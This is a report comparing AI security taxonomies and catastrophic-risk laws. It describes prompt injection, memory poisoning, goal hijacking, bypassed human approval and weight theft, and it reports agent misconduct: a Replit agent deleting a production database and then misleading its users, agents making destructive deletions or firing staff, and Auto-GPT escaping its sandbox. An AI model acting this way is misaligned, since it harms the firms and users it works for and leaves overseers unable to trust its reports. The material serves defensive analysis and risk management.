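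The first four items correspond fairly closely to NIST's classes for predictive systems. "Model flaws" aren't attacks, and the term could cover weaknesses that Vassilev and colleagues would exclude. The list's vocabulary is also dated, since it omits prompt injection. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the software to rank it first, a regulator would probably treat that as model evasion, because the input is designed to change the result. A provider could reply that the model made no mistake and followed an instruction it could read. The article's opening duty seems to answer that objection, since the applicant is an unauthorised third party who altered the output. It works less well against a recruiter who is authorised to use the software and abuses it.

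### MITRE ATLAS and the steps of an attack

An attack usually takes several steps, and a single label leaves out most of them. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, has long kept ATT&CK, a database of the methods computer intruders use. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is its counterpart for attacks on AI.

ATLAS has four kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting into a system or staying there. A technique is how they do it. Mitigations are measures that prevent or detect a technique, and case studies trace incidents and research demonstrations step by step. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, two of the tactics are specific to AI. One is gaining access to the model, which can range from querying it over the internet to having a copy of its parameters. The other is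 preparing the attack, for example by training a stand-in model offline and practising on it.

The attacker behind the fake invoice might first find out which suppliers the firm uses, which ATLAS calls reconnaissance. The planted text then makes the assistant accept the new account (execution) and save it to memory (persistence), so that next month's payment also goes to the wrong account. Finally, the money goes to the attacker (impact). Each step is a place to look for a safeguard, and some safeguards are easy to add. The firm may not be able to stop the text from misleading the model, but it can stop the assistant from saving bank details to memory.

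The counts in MITRE ATLAS change quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. By August 2026, the training organisation EC-Council was citing MITRE for 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 appears to include sub-techniques, since CyberDefenders give about 101 techniques for the May 2026 release and about 170 with sub-techniques. Counting both, the total rose from 112 to roughly 170. Much of the increase came from a project in which companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped MITRE fill gaps, especially on agents. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so any count should be quoted with its release.

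With that many techniques, a small firm needs a way to choose. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added a field called technique maturity, which grades the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked on a realistic system, for example in an exercise where a friendly team plays the attacker. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that sorts the matrix by this grade.

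The firm could reasonably start with the realized techniques. But the grade depends on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it, so successful attacks that go undetected don't count towards it. The grade also doesn't reflect how often a technique is used or how much damage it does, and one well-documented incident is enough for the top grade.

### OWASP's top ten for 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, tries to rank the risks in its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. It published the third version in early August 2026. For the earlier versions, hundreds of practitioners voted on what worried them. According to OWASP (2026), the project also tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents for the third version.

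According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders wanted to keep one unusual year of data from overriding the vote, while still letting a wide gap between the vote and the incident data move an entry.

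An SC Media article produced with OWASP gives the new order, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) traces each entry to the 2025 list.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
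| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, and it rose because more firms now run agents. Unbounded consumption rose as far as any other entry, though perhaps not in importance. An attacker can now send one request that costs little to send but triggers a lot of expensive computing. Improper output handling means that other software uses a model's output without checking it. Invicti reports that OWASP widened this entry's scope, but it still fell five places, which means only that other entries moved above it.

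The oddest result is that prompt injection ranks first. On the incident data alone, it wouldn't have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against it, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. This may well be true, but the data can't confirm it, because recorded cases would also be few if attackers seldom tried it or if people filed each case under its consequence. For example, when planted text makes an assistant leak a price list, a database may list the incident only as a disclosure. A better reason to rank prompt injection first, which doesn't depend on the incident count, is that nobody has found a reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a model.

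Misinformation has the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti. It rose only from ninth to seventh because the incident record counts for just a quarter of the ranking. A firm that cares more about past incidents than about practitioners' fears should probably treat seventh place as too low.

OWASP's misinformation category includes confident errors that lead an agent to act, so it covers the misread digit, which involves no attacker and has no place in NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Excessive agency describes how the firm set up its system rather than an attack, and the firm can change that the same day by removing a permission. Mixing attacks with other failures makes the list untidy as a classification but rather good as a guide to what to fix. Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted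 by ReversingLabs, argues that an AI system needs plenty of agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting it will leave firms less secure. That might be true of software that maintains itself, but it's a weak reason to let an invoice assistant release money.

OWASP maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK, the AI RMF and AI 600-1. Invicti's list of the nine doesn't include NIST's AI 100-2, so a firm that uses that report's attack IDs would have to match them to the OWASP risks itself. A separate OWASP list covers agents.

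### RAND's tiers of attackers

A defender can't predict how much effort an attacker will make from the attacker's goal or technique alone. A teenager and an intelligence service might both want a copy of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues graded attackers by their resources in a report on protecting weights, published in 2024 by RAND, a US research organisation. They call the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

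| Attacker | Who | Rough scale of one operation | Level that would probably stop most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
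| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a developer that has reached SL4 is not close to SL5. OC3 is also a slightly awkward category because it includes both an unhappy employee with a badge and a foreign crime gang, which need very different defences.

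To connect the attackers to the security levels, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways of stealing weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each tier of attacker, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.) The security levels describe an outcome, which makes them harder to fake than a checklist but also harder to verify, because a developer can't test its defences against a real thousand-person intelligence operation.

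The tiers suit theft of weights but don't transfer well to other attacks. An OC1 amateur can send the e-mail assistant a planted invoice as easily as an OC5 state can, because the assistant reads whatever arrives. The dollar figures may also become outdated. People who worked on the RAND report warn, in a proposal published by the US think tank IFP, that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, an operation that took ten professionals in 2024 may soon take two.

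Developers and policy writers now use the levels mainly as a shared scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend security for the company's models. The IFP proposal calls for a national programme to reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write requirements for that level, aimed at the data centres where companies develop the most advanced models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme from weights to research ideas. It matches five new levels to the same five attackers and lists 44 ways the ideas could get out, including a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It describes the protection an idea would probably need against a given attacker, but leaves open which ideas deserve protection.

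### Does a longer list of techniques mean a more dangerous attacker?

Security analysts often judge intruders by the range of techniques they use, assuming that someone who can break in, hide, move from one computer to another and steal data must be skilled and well funded. AI could undermine that assumption, because a model can supply skills its user lacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) tested that assumption on people who had misused Claude, Anthropic's model.

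Anthropic's staff analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarized what the person had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 different techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

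The score adds its parts, whereas the traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies them. If a curious beginner accidentally gets a model to produce a working computer worm, malicious intent is zero, so multiplying would give a score of zero. Adding the parts still gives a score that reflects the worm. Guru and colleagues accept that, as a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

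The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in risk. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have signalled a well-resourced group five years earlier. Technical skill had a similarly weak correlation with risk (0.28) once they removed skill from the score.

The group they label GTG-1002, for example, ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts in the lowest risk band. It stood out because it built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and choose the next step itself. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so an analyst could label all 30 techniques correctly and still miss the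 most important fact about the campaign.

The techniques people used were more informative than the number of techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to help write malware, so this does little to distinguish one account from another. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues say it gives activities such as lateral movement the highest risk weights.

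The sample is also limited to people whom Anthropic caught on its own products and who left enough detail to map. An account with a fuller record will tend to show more techniques, whatever its owner's ability. Anthropic itself supplied the model, the data and the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The weak correlation is more convincing than this trend, partly because it goes against what analysts would have expected and partly because the GTG-1002 case doesn't depend on the statistics.

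ATT&CK has changed since the study. Defence evasion, or avoiding detection, was the largest tactic in the study, and 84% of the accounts used it. In April 2026, version 19 split it into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). By October, MITRE counted 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks. Anyone repeating the study would have to re-sort the old data before comparing it with new cases. Guru and colleagues want a larger change, with new categories for attacks that a model directs on its own, and they say that Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

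## What changes when the system is an agent?

A single answer from a language model is fairly easy to judge, because a person can read it and decide whether it is false, abusive or dangerous. But an e-mail assistant may take forty steps to settle a morning's invoices, and the sequence can do harm even when every step looks acceptable.

Tools are one reason. Opening a supplier's price list is part of the assistant's job, and so is answering a supplier's question, but if it opens one firm's list and then answers another firm, it has leaked the prices. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes harmful sequences of legitimate tools that stay "in policy" from start to finish. (He co-leads OWASP's work on agents.)

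Memory lets an error take effect long after it is introduced. If the assistant saves a false note in March and acts on it in May, a reviewer who reads only the May messages will find nothing wrong. Delegation can give an agent authority it should not have. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a second agent that should have had fewer rights. The token remains valid, and an attacker gets the second agent to make a private code repository public. Long sessions are also a problem because a model interprets each new message in light of what it has already read.

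*Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, combines several of these in an invented case. An agent that indexes a company's documents reads what looks like an internal memo suggesting that rarely opened material is less useful. From then on, it gives low scores to security advisories because few people open them. Other agents and the staff rely on its index, so a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. The investigators find no broken rule, since the agent had permission to read every document it read. Snyk distinguishes between what an agent has permission to do and how many others depend on its output, which can grow for months without anyone granting new permissions.

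Older classifications don't handle agent failures well. They usually assign each event one cause and one life-cycle stage, but nearly everything of interest with an agent happens in deployment, so knowing the stage does little to narrow down what went wrong.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of April 2025

In April 2025, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The taxonomy draws on the team's own tests, discussions across the company and interviews with outside developers. The team calls its method a failure mode and effects analysis but publishes no scores for severity, occurrence or detection.

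Microsoft's taxonomy sorts 27 failure modes in two ways. The first separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. The second separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones, which also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

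| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, including loss of an organisation's own knowledge, and an agent that puts its task ahead of people's safety | 6, including a false agent that impersonates a real one, and interference with the order in which agents act |
| Existing | 7, including invented facts, misread instructions, and approval requests too vague for real consent | 10, including memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection and excessive agency |

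Security failures are mostly attacks and safety failures are mostly accidents, but excessive agency is classed as a security failure even though its example is an accident. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to the whole personnel system, fires the employee. Misinterpretation of instructions is classed as a safety failure, and its example is similar. A user talking about one record tells the agent to get rid of it, and the agent deletes the entire table. A firm that assigned security and safety failures to different departments would separate these two nearly identical mistakes.

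Sources also use different terms for the same failure. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-domain prompt injection", or XPIA. Bryan and colleagues consider it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because it is so common in systems that read outside data and can lead to so many other failures.

### The e-mail assistant with a poisoned memory

The taxonomy comes with an experiment on an assistant much like the one in this report. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could respond to a message, ignore it or notify its owner. Its memory held procedures, past events and facts, and it decided what to store and when to look it up.

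Bryan and colleagues first sent the agent one message that planted a false standing instruction in its memory, telling it to copy certain mail to an outsider. They then sent 30 test messages, ten for each of the three responses. The ten that called for a reply all concerned the company's internal code, the subject of the planted instruction.

The assistant sent the outsider 4 of those 10. The attack failed in the other 6 cases because the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the team changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, as many developers would do to improve the assistant, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly, so a firm watching for a general drop in quality would not have noticed the attack.

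A result of 4 out of 10 messages is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, and the test covered only one older model in one arrangement. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a current product. The explanation for the increase is more persuasive, because any assistant that relies more on its memory will also rely more on whatever an attacker has put there.

Bryan and colleagues propose requiring outside validation of every memory update and checking what the assistant retrieves before it acts on it. Validating every update would be tedious for a busy firm, though perhaps not if the requirement applied only to bank details. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) follows the same approach, and its first design principle is to establish intent and provenance before the system stores anything. The document draws on cases that outside researchers reported to Microsoft,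 so the problem was no longer confined to testing.

### The seven categories added in 2026

The red team revised the taxonomy in June 2026, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons. The first was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026 and that MITRE also investigated. An audit soon after its release found 512 vulnerabilities, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The second was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual way to connect models to outside tools. MCP-related software had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. The third was the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the fourth was a year of red-team engagements against agents in use.

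| New category | What goes wrong | With the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from outside carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A new invoice plugin changes how it chooses accounts |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job redirect the agent's final goal | It still settles invoices, but for somebody else's benefit |
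| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permission it lacks, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | A scheduling agent passes itself off as the finance agent |
| Computer-use visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but misdirects the agent | A supplier's web page leads it to the wrong form |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | The first message makes it less careful with the tenth |
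| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools | One tool overrides the behaviour of another |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, structure or approval rules | It tells a stranger which payments need approval |

These categories overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise or as MCP abuse, so two testers might file the same finding differently. Still, the list includes session context contamination, which a filter on single messages would miss because no individual step sets off a safeguard. An analyst would have to examine the whole session to notice it, and Microsoft reports that most of the systems it tested had no way to do this.

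Capability disclosure is more serious in an agent than in a chatbot, where leaked instructions usually cause only embarrassment. With an agent, a black-box attacker can gain much of a white-box attacker's knowledge, often just by asking. The red team's most damaging attack chains frequently depended on such disclosure.

Microsoft reports that human approval was the safeguard its testers bypassed most consistently. The testers also saw indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together, because one successful injection could plant a memory that affected later sessions.

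These findings are better than the forecasts they replaced, which rested partly on interviews and on threat models of systems that did not exist yet. But they come from one company's engagements, and the company describes frequencies only in words. It does not say how many engagements there were, so "high frequency" could mean eight systems out of ten or eighty out of a hundred, and outsiders cannot calculate a rate or compare products. The company also says in the announcement that the year's work falsified some of the earlier predictions, but it does not list them, which would have been at least as useful as the seven additions.

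Red teaming also affects which failures are found, because red teams play attackers. All seven categories involve an adversary who plants, exploits or asks for something. An assistant that splits a payment once a month to meet a deadline might not do so during a week of testing.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP (2025) published a list of risks for agents in December 2025, as a companion to its list for language model applications. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. A year later, OWASP's page for the list still had that first edition. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative. They are easier to use when grouped by what fails.

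| What fails | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent's purpose | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI10 Rogue Agents |
| The limits on what it can do | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| The material it relies on | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| The links between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures |
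| The judgement of the person in charge | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) pairs most of its entries with an incident. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which an email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out private data. The victim didn't have to click on anything, and Copilot used the victim's own permissions.

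The entries about limits concern an agent with too much power or too little supervision. The access token that leaked to a weaker agent belongs under ASI03. For ASI05, Sotiropoulos cites Auto-GPT, an early agent that ran commands from a web page and escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. A small firm can do more about these entries than about the others by giving an agent no more freedom than its task needs, a principle known as "least agency".

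Supply chain vulnerabilities and memory poisoning both involve an agent relying on something it shouldn't, a component in the first case and a stored note or earlier message in the second. Memory poisoning can be harder to clean up, because a firm can uninstall a bad plugin quickly but may have to read through months of notes to find the false one. In the Gemini case that Sotiropoulos uses for ASI06, Google's assistant was still giving wrong answers weeks after the false material entered its memory.

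Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example, an agent that monitors a network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alarm and begin isolating parts of the network, which causes an outage. A better detector would help, and so would a rule that no agent may shut anything down based only on one other agent's report.

The example for ASI09 could describe the firm with the e-mail assistant. A poisoned memory influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The employee used the approval gate but relied on the assistant's own account of its work.

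OWASP's names for the risks vary. Its press release calls the first risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and Sotiropoulos's slides use both "injection" and "poisoning" for ASI06. It therefore helps to keep the numbers when copying the list into a risk register.

### How well the two lists match

Both lists cover planted goals, poisoned memory, compromised components, agents that trust each other too readily, and people who approve what they shouldn't. This agreement is weaker evidence for the categories than it looks, because a small group of people who read each other's drafts will tend to arrive at similar ones. Pete Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team sat on OWASP's expert review board, as did Apostol Vassilev, who led NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents.

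Microsoft's list covers more kinds of harm to people, including emotional attachment to an agent, bias that grows as agents pass it on, and an organisation losing the knowledge to do its own work. In the last case, a firm hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody left at the firm knows how to produce the accounts. OWASP's agent list, which is about security, has no separate entry for any of these harms or for visual attacks on agents that use a screen. It does have separate entries for cascading failures and rogue agents, which Microsoft covers only in pieces.

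Risk categories with the same or similar names can differ in scope. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking" for a narrow case, in which the redirecting instructions appear to fit the task and the agent is not fully compromised. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises OWASP's broader ASI01 as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decision path, so it would also cover an agent that keeps its goal but pursues it in a harmful way. Similarly, ASI06 includes both stored notes and the text the agent is currently working with, while Microsoft divides these risks into memory poisoning, poisoned knowledge bases and session context contamination. A firm that equated ASI06 with Microsoft's "memory poisoning" could mark the risk as covered but have no safeguard for a long session.

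Microsoft defines AI memory poisoning as the work of an external actor, and MITRE ATLAS lists it as a technique, AML.T0080. Both largely or entirely leave out memory errors that an agent introduces itself. If an assistant misreads a digit on a bad scan and saves the wrong account number to its notes, next month's payment will go to the wrong account, just as it would if an attacker had planted the number. The closest label for this case is an ordinary error with lasting effects.

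### Does the agent itself count as a threat?

NIST's threat sources include accidental ones, so they could in principle include an agent. Only some of the documents have a category for an agent that does harm without outside interference.

| Term | Where it appears | Does it require an outside attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Microsoft, June 2026 | Yes |
| Agent goal hijack | OWASP, ASI01 | Yes |
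| Misaligned outputs | NIST AI 100-2 | Yes |
| Rogue agents | OWASP, ASI10 | No, although an attack may start it |
| Agent misalignment | Microsoft, April 2025 | No |
| SI control incident | NIST, NSA and CISA | No, and an adversary's instruction rules it out |

NIST's "misaligned outputs" is the most misleading of these terms because it sounds like a fault of the model, although the taxonomy it belongs to covers only attacks. Microsoft's "goal hijacking" is clearer because its definition refers to adversarial instructions.

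In 2025, Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft used a broader concept, "agent misalignment", which they define as an agent pursuing a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wanted. They say it can come from flawed data or models as well as from attacks. But they treat it as an effect of other failures, listing it for all six novel security failures and none of the novel safety failures. In one of those safety failures, an agent that is supposed to add entries to a database runs short of storage and deletes all the existing entries to make room. That seems a clear case of an agent pursuing something nobody wanted, yet the listed effects are harm to users and loss of trust.

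Sources disagree about what OWASP's rogue agents category, ASI10, covers. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, from the security company Indusface, says it covers misalignment that develops without any attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* says an outside compromise can begin the process, but the agent's later behavior defines the category, and Snyk reads it the same way. Sotiropoulos supports this broader reading, describing a rogue agent as "misaligned or compromised", though an overview slide from the release candidate mentions only compromised or malicious agents.

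No attacker was involved when a Replit coding agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which may suggest that the agent had more of a plan than it did. In his slides, Sotiropoulos himself warns against imagining a "Terminator" and cites OpenAI research that links made-up answers to an emphasis on always giving an answer.

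Defining the category by behaviour is practical because a firm should stop an agent that starts deleting things before looking for the cause. Snyk recommends preserving the agent's memory and a record of its recent actions, because otherwise nobody may be able to tell an attack from drift. The disadvantage is that one incident can be counted twice. If planted text makes an agent misbehave, the incident would fall under ASI01 for how it began and ASI10 for what followed, so a firm comparing the number of incidents in each category needs to record both cause and behaviour.

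Snyk compares rogue agents to a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital that didn't involve a language model. A faulty software update left one server running old code, which placed trades that nobody intended and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was authorised, there was no intruder for a security team to find, and the software had no goals of its own.

So the firm can write a threat model for the assistant without deciding whether it has motives. The assistant can prepare payments, read mail from suppliers, edit its own notes, divide a task into smaller ones and try again when blocked. Its goal is to get an invoice settled by Friday. The thresholds for loss of control in company safety frameworks concern far more capable systems. A filter on incoming mail does not protect against an assistant that splits payments on its own. A weekly limit on the total paid to each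 supplier, enforced by the payment system where the assistant cannot change it, would restrict the loss whether the cause was planted text, a misread instruction or the deadline.

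## What counts as a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards does it trigger?

A misdirected supplier payment isn't officially a catastrophe, even if it ruins the firm that made it. But the model behind the e-mail assistant may also be used in banks, hospitals and power companies. The EU, California and New York have each defined which harms from such a model are serious enough to need special rules. Their definitions overlap less than their shared terms suggest.

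### Three legal definitions

The EU's term is "systemic risk". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), has a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread widely through the products built on those models. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out what developers should do about it. The chapter is part of a code of practice, which CSET notes is voluntary. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Those duties fall on the company that trained the assistant's model, not on the firm that uses the assistant.

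Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text unofficially. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model enables an attack or accident
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
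- harmful manipulation, where a model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code gives no casualty figure for any of the four listed systemic risks. Signatories must also look for others outside the list, and the Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder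 or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than another chatbot.

The New York State Senate's bill amending the RAISE Act (2026) copies most of California's definition word for word. The original RAISE bill concerned harm to 100 or more people, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An early draft of SB 53 also used 100, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts, and she agreed amendments with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect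 on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four specified risks, plus others the developer identifies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Who has the main duties | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same, with a few extra qualifiers |
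| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | None in the Code; the AI Act has its own fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The comparison of scope comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and the state penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two state laws also differ in a few words that may matter later. California requires developers to publish a framework describing how they "approach" their thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them.

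### One attack under each definition

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into the computers of 30 hospitals in Europe and the United States. Gang members read each result and tell the model what to try next. The hospitals lose their records and monitors for a week, and 60 patients die.

Under the EU Code, this case counts as cyber offence because the Code's description includes making attacks easier for malicious actors. In California and New York, the 60 deaths exceed the threshold of 50, but the model's conduct may not qualify, because it gave no help with a CBRN weapon and obeyed its user throughout. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the gang supervised everything. If the gang had given one instruction and left the model to act unsupervised, the same deaths would count.

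A court might reject that reading. SB 53's opening findings mention both malicious use and AI-enabled hacking, and a lawyer could argue that supervision by criminals isn't "meaningful". Until a court decides, the developer can't be sure whether it must report the attack to either state, because both require reports of harm from a catastrophic risk and the attack may fall outside that definition. Under the Code, it would have to report a cyberattack within five days, or within two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

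A campaign that used the model to mislead three million voters would count as harmful manipulation under the Code but fall outside the state definitions, since nobody is hurt and no property is lost. Damage that builds up across separate incidents can also fall outside them. If ten thousand e-mail assistants each lost $200,000 to separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but the states count only damage from a single incident. It is unclear whether one shared flaw would make the ten thousand frauds a single incident.

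### How a capability threshold works

These definitions describe harms, but a developer has to decide what to do with a model that hasn't harmed anybody yet. Nobody can measure the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened. A developer can measure what a model is able to do, and so the EU Code and the company frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The method has five steps:

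1. Name a pathway from the model to the harm, including who would use the model and where they now get stuck.
2. Set a threshold at the ability that would get them past that point.
3. Test whether the model has the ability.
4. If it does, or if the tests can't rule it out, apply the safeguards that the threshold requires.
5. Judge the residual risk, and decide whether to go ahead.

Signatories of the Code must set measurable thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", for each of the four specified risks. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities.

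The Code divides the resulting safeguards into two groups. The first group, safety mitigations, limits what people can get out of the model. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access before everyone else. These mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions.

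Security mitigations protect the model's weights. The developer keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, limits and checks the staff who can reach them, and runs models in closed environments. At a minimum, the developer must plan for insiders and for a non-state group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This group is close to the third of RAND's five tiers of attackers. The developer must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what the model can do. The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders, so a developer has to consider a model that copies its own weights out as well as an employee who takes a bribe. The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one already free to download, presumably because an attacker would gain nothing by stealing it.

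At the last step, a signatory may go ahead only if the risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin in case the model improves later, the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. It must tell the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that argument would no longer hold. The Code doesn't put a figure on "acceptable", so each signatory writes its own criterion and applies it.

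### What three companies track

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the first versions of their frameworks before any of these laws existed, and the frameworks don't cover quite the same harms.
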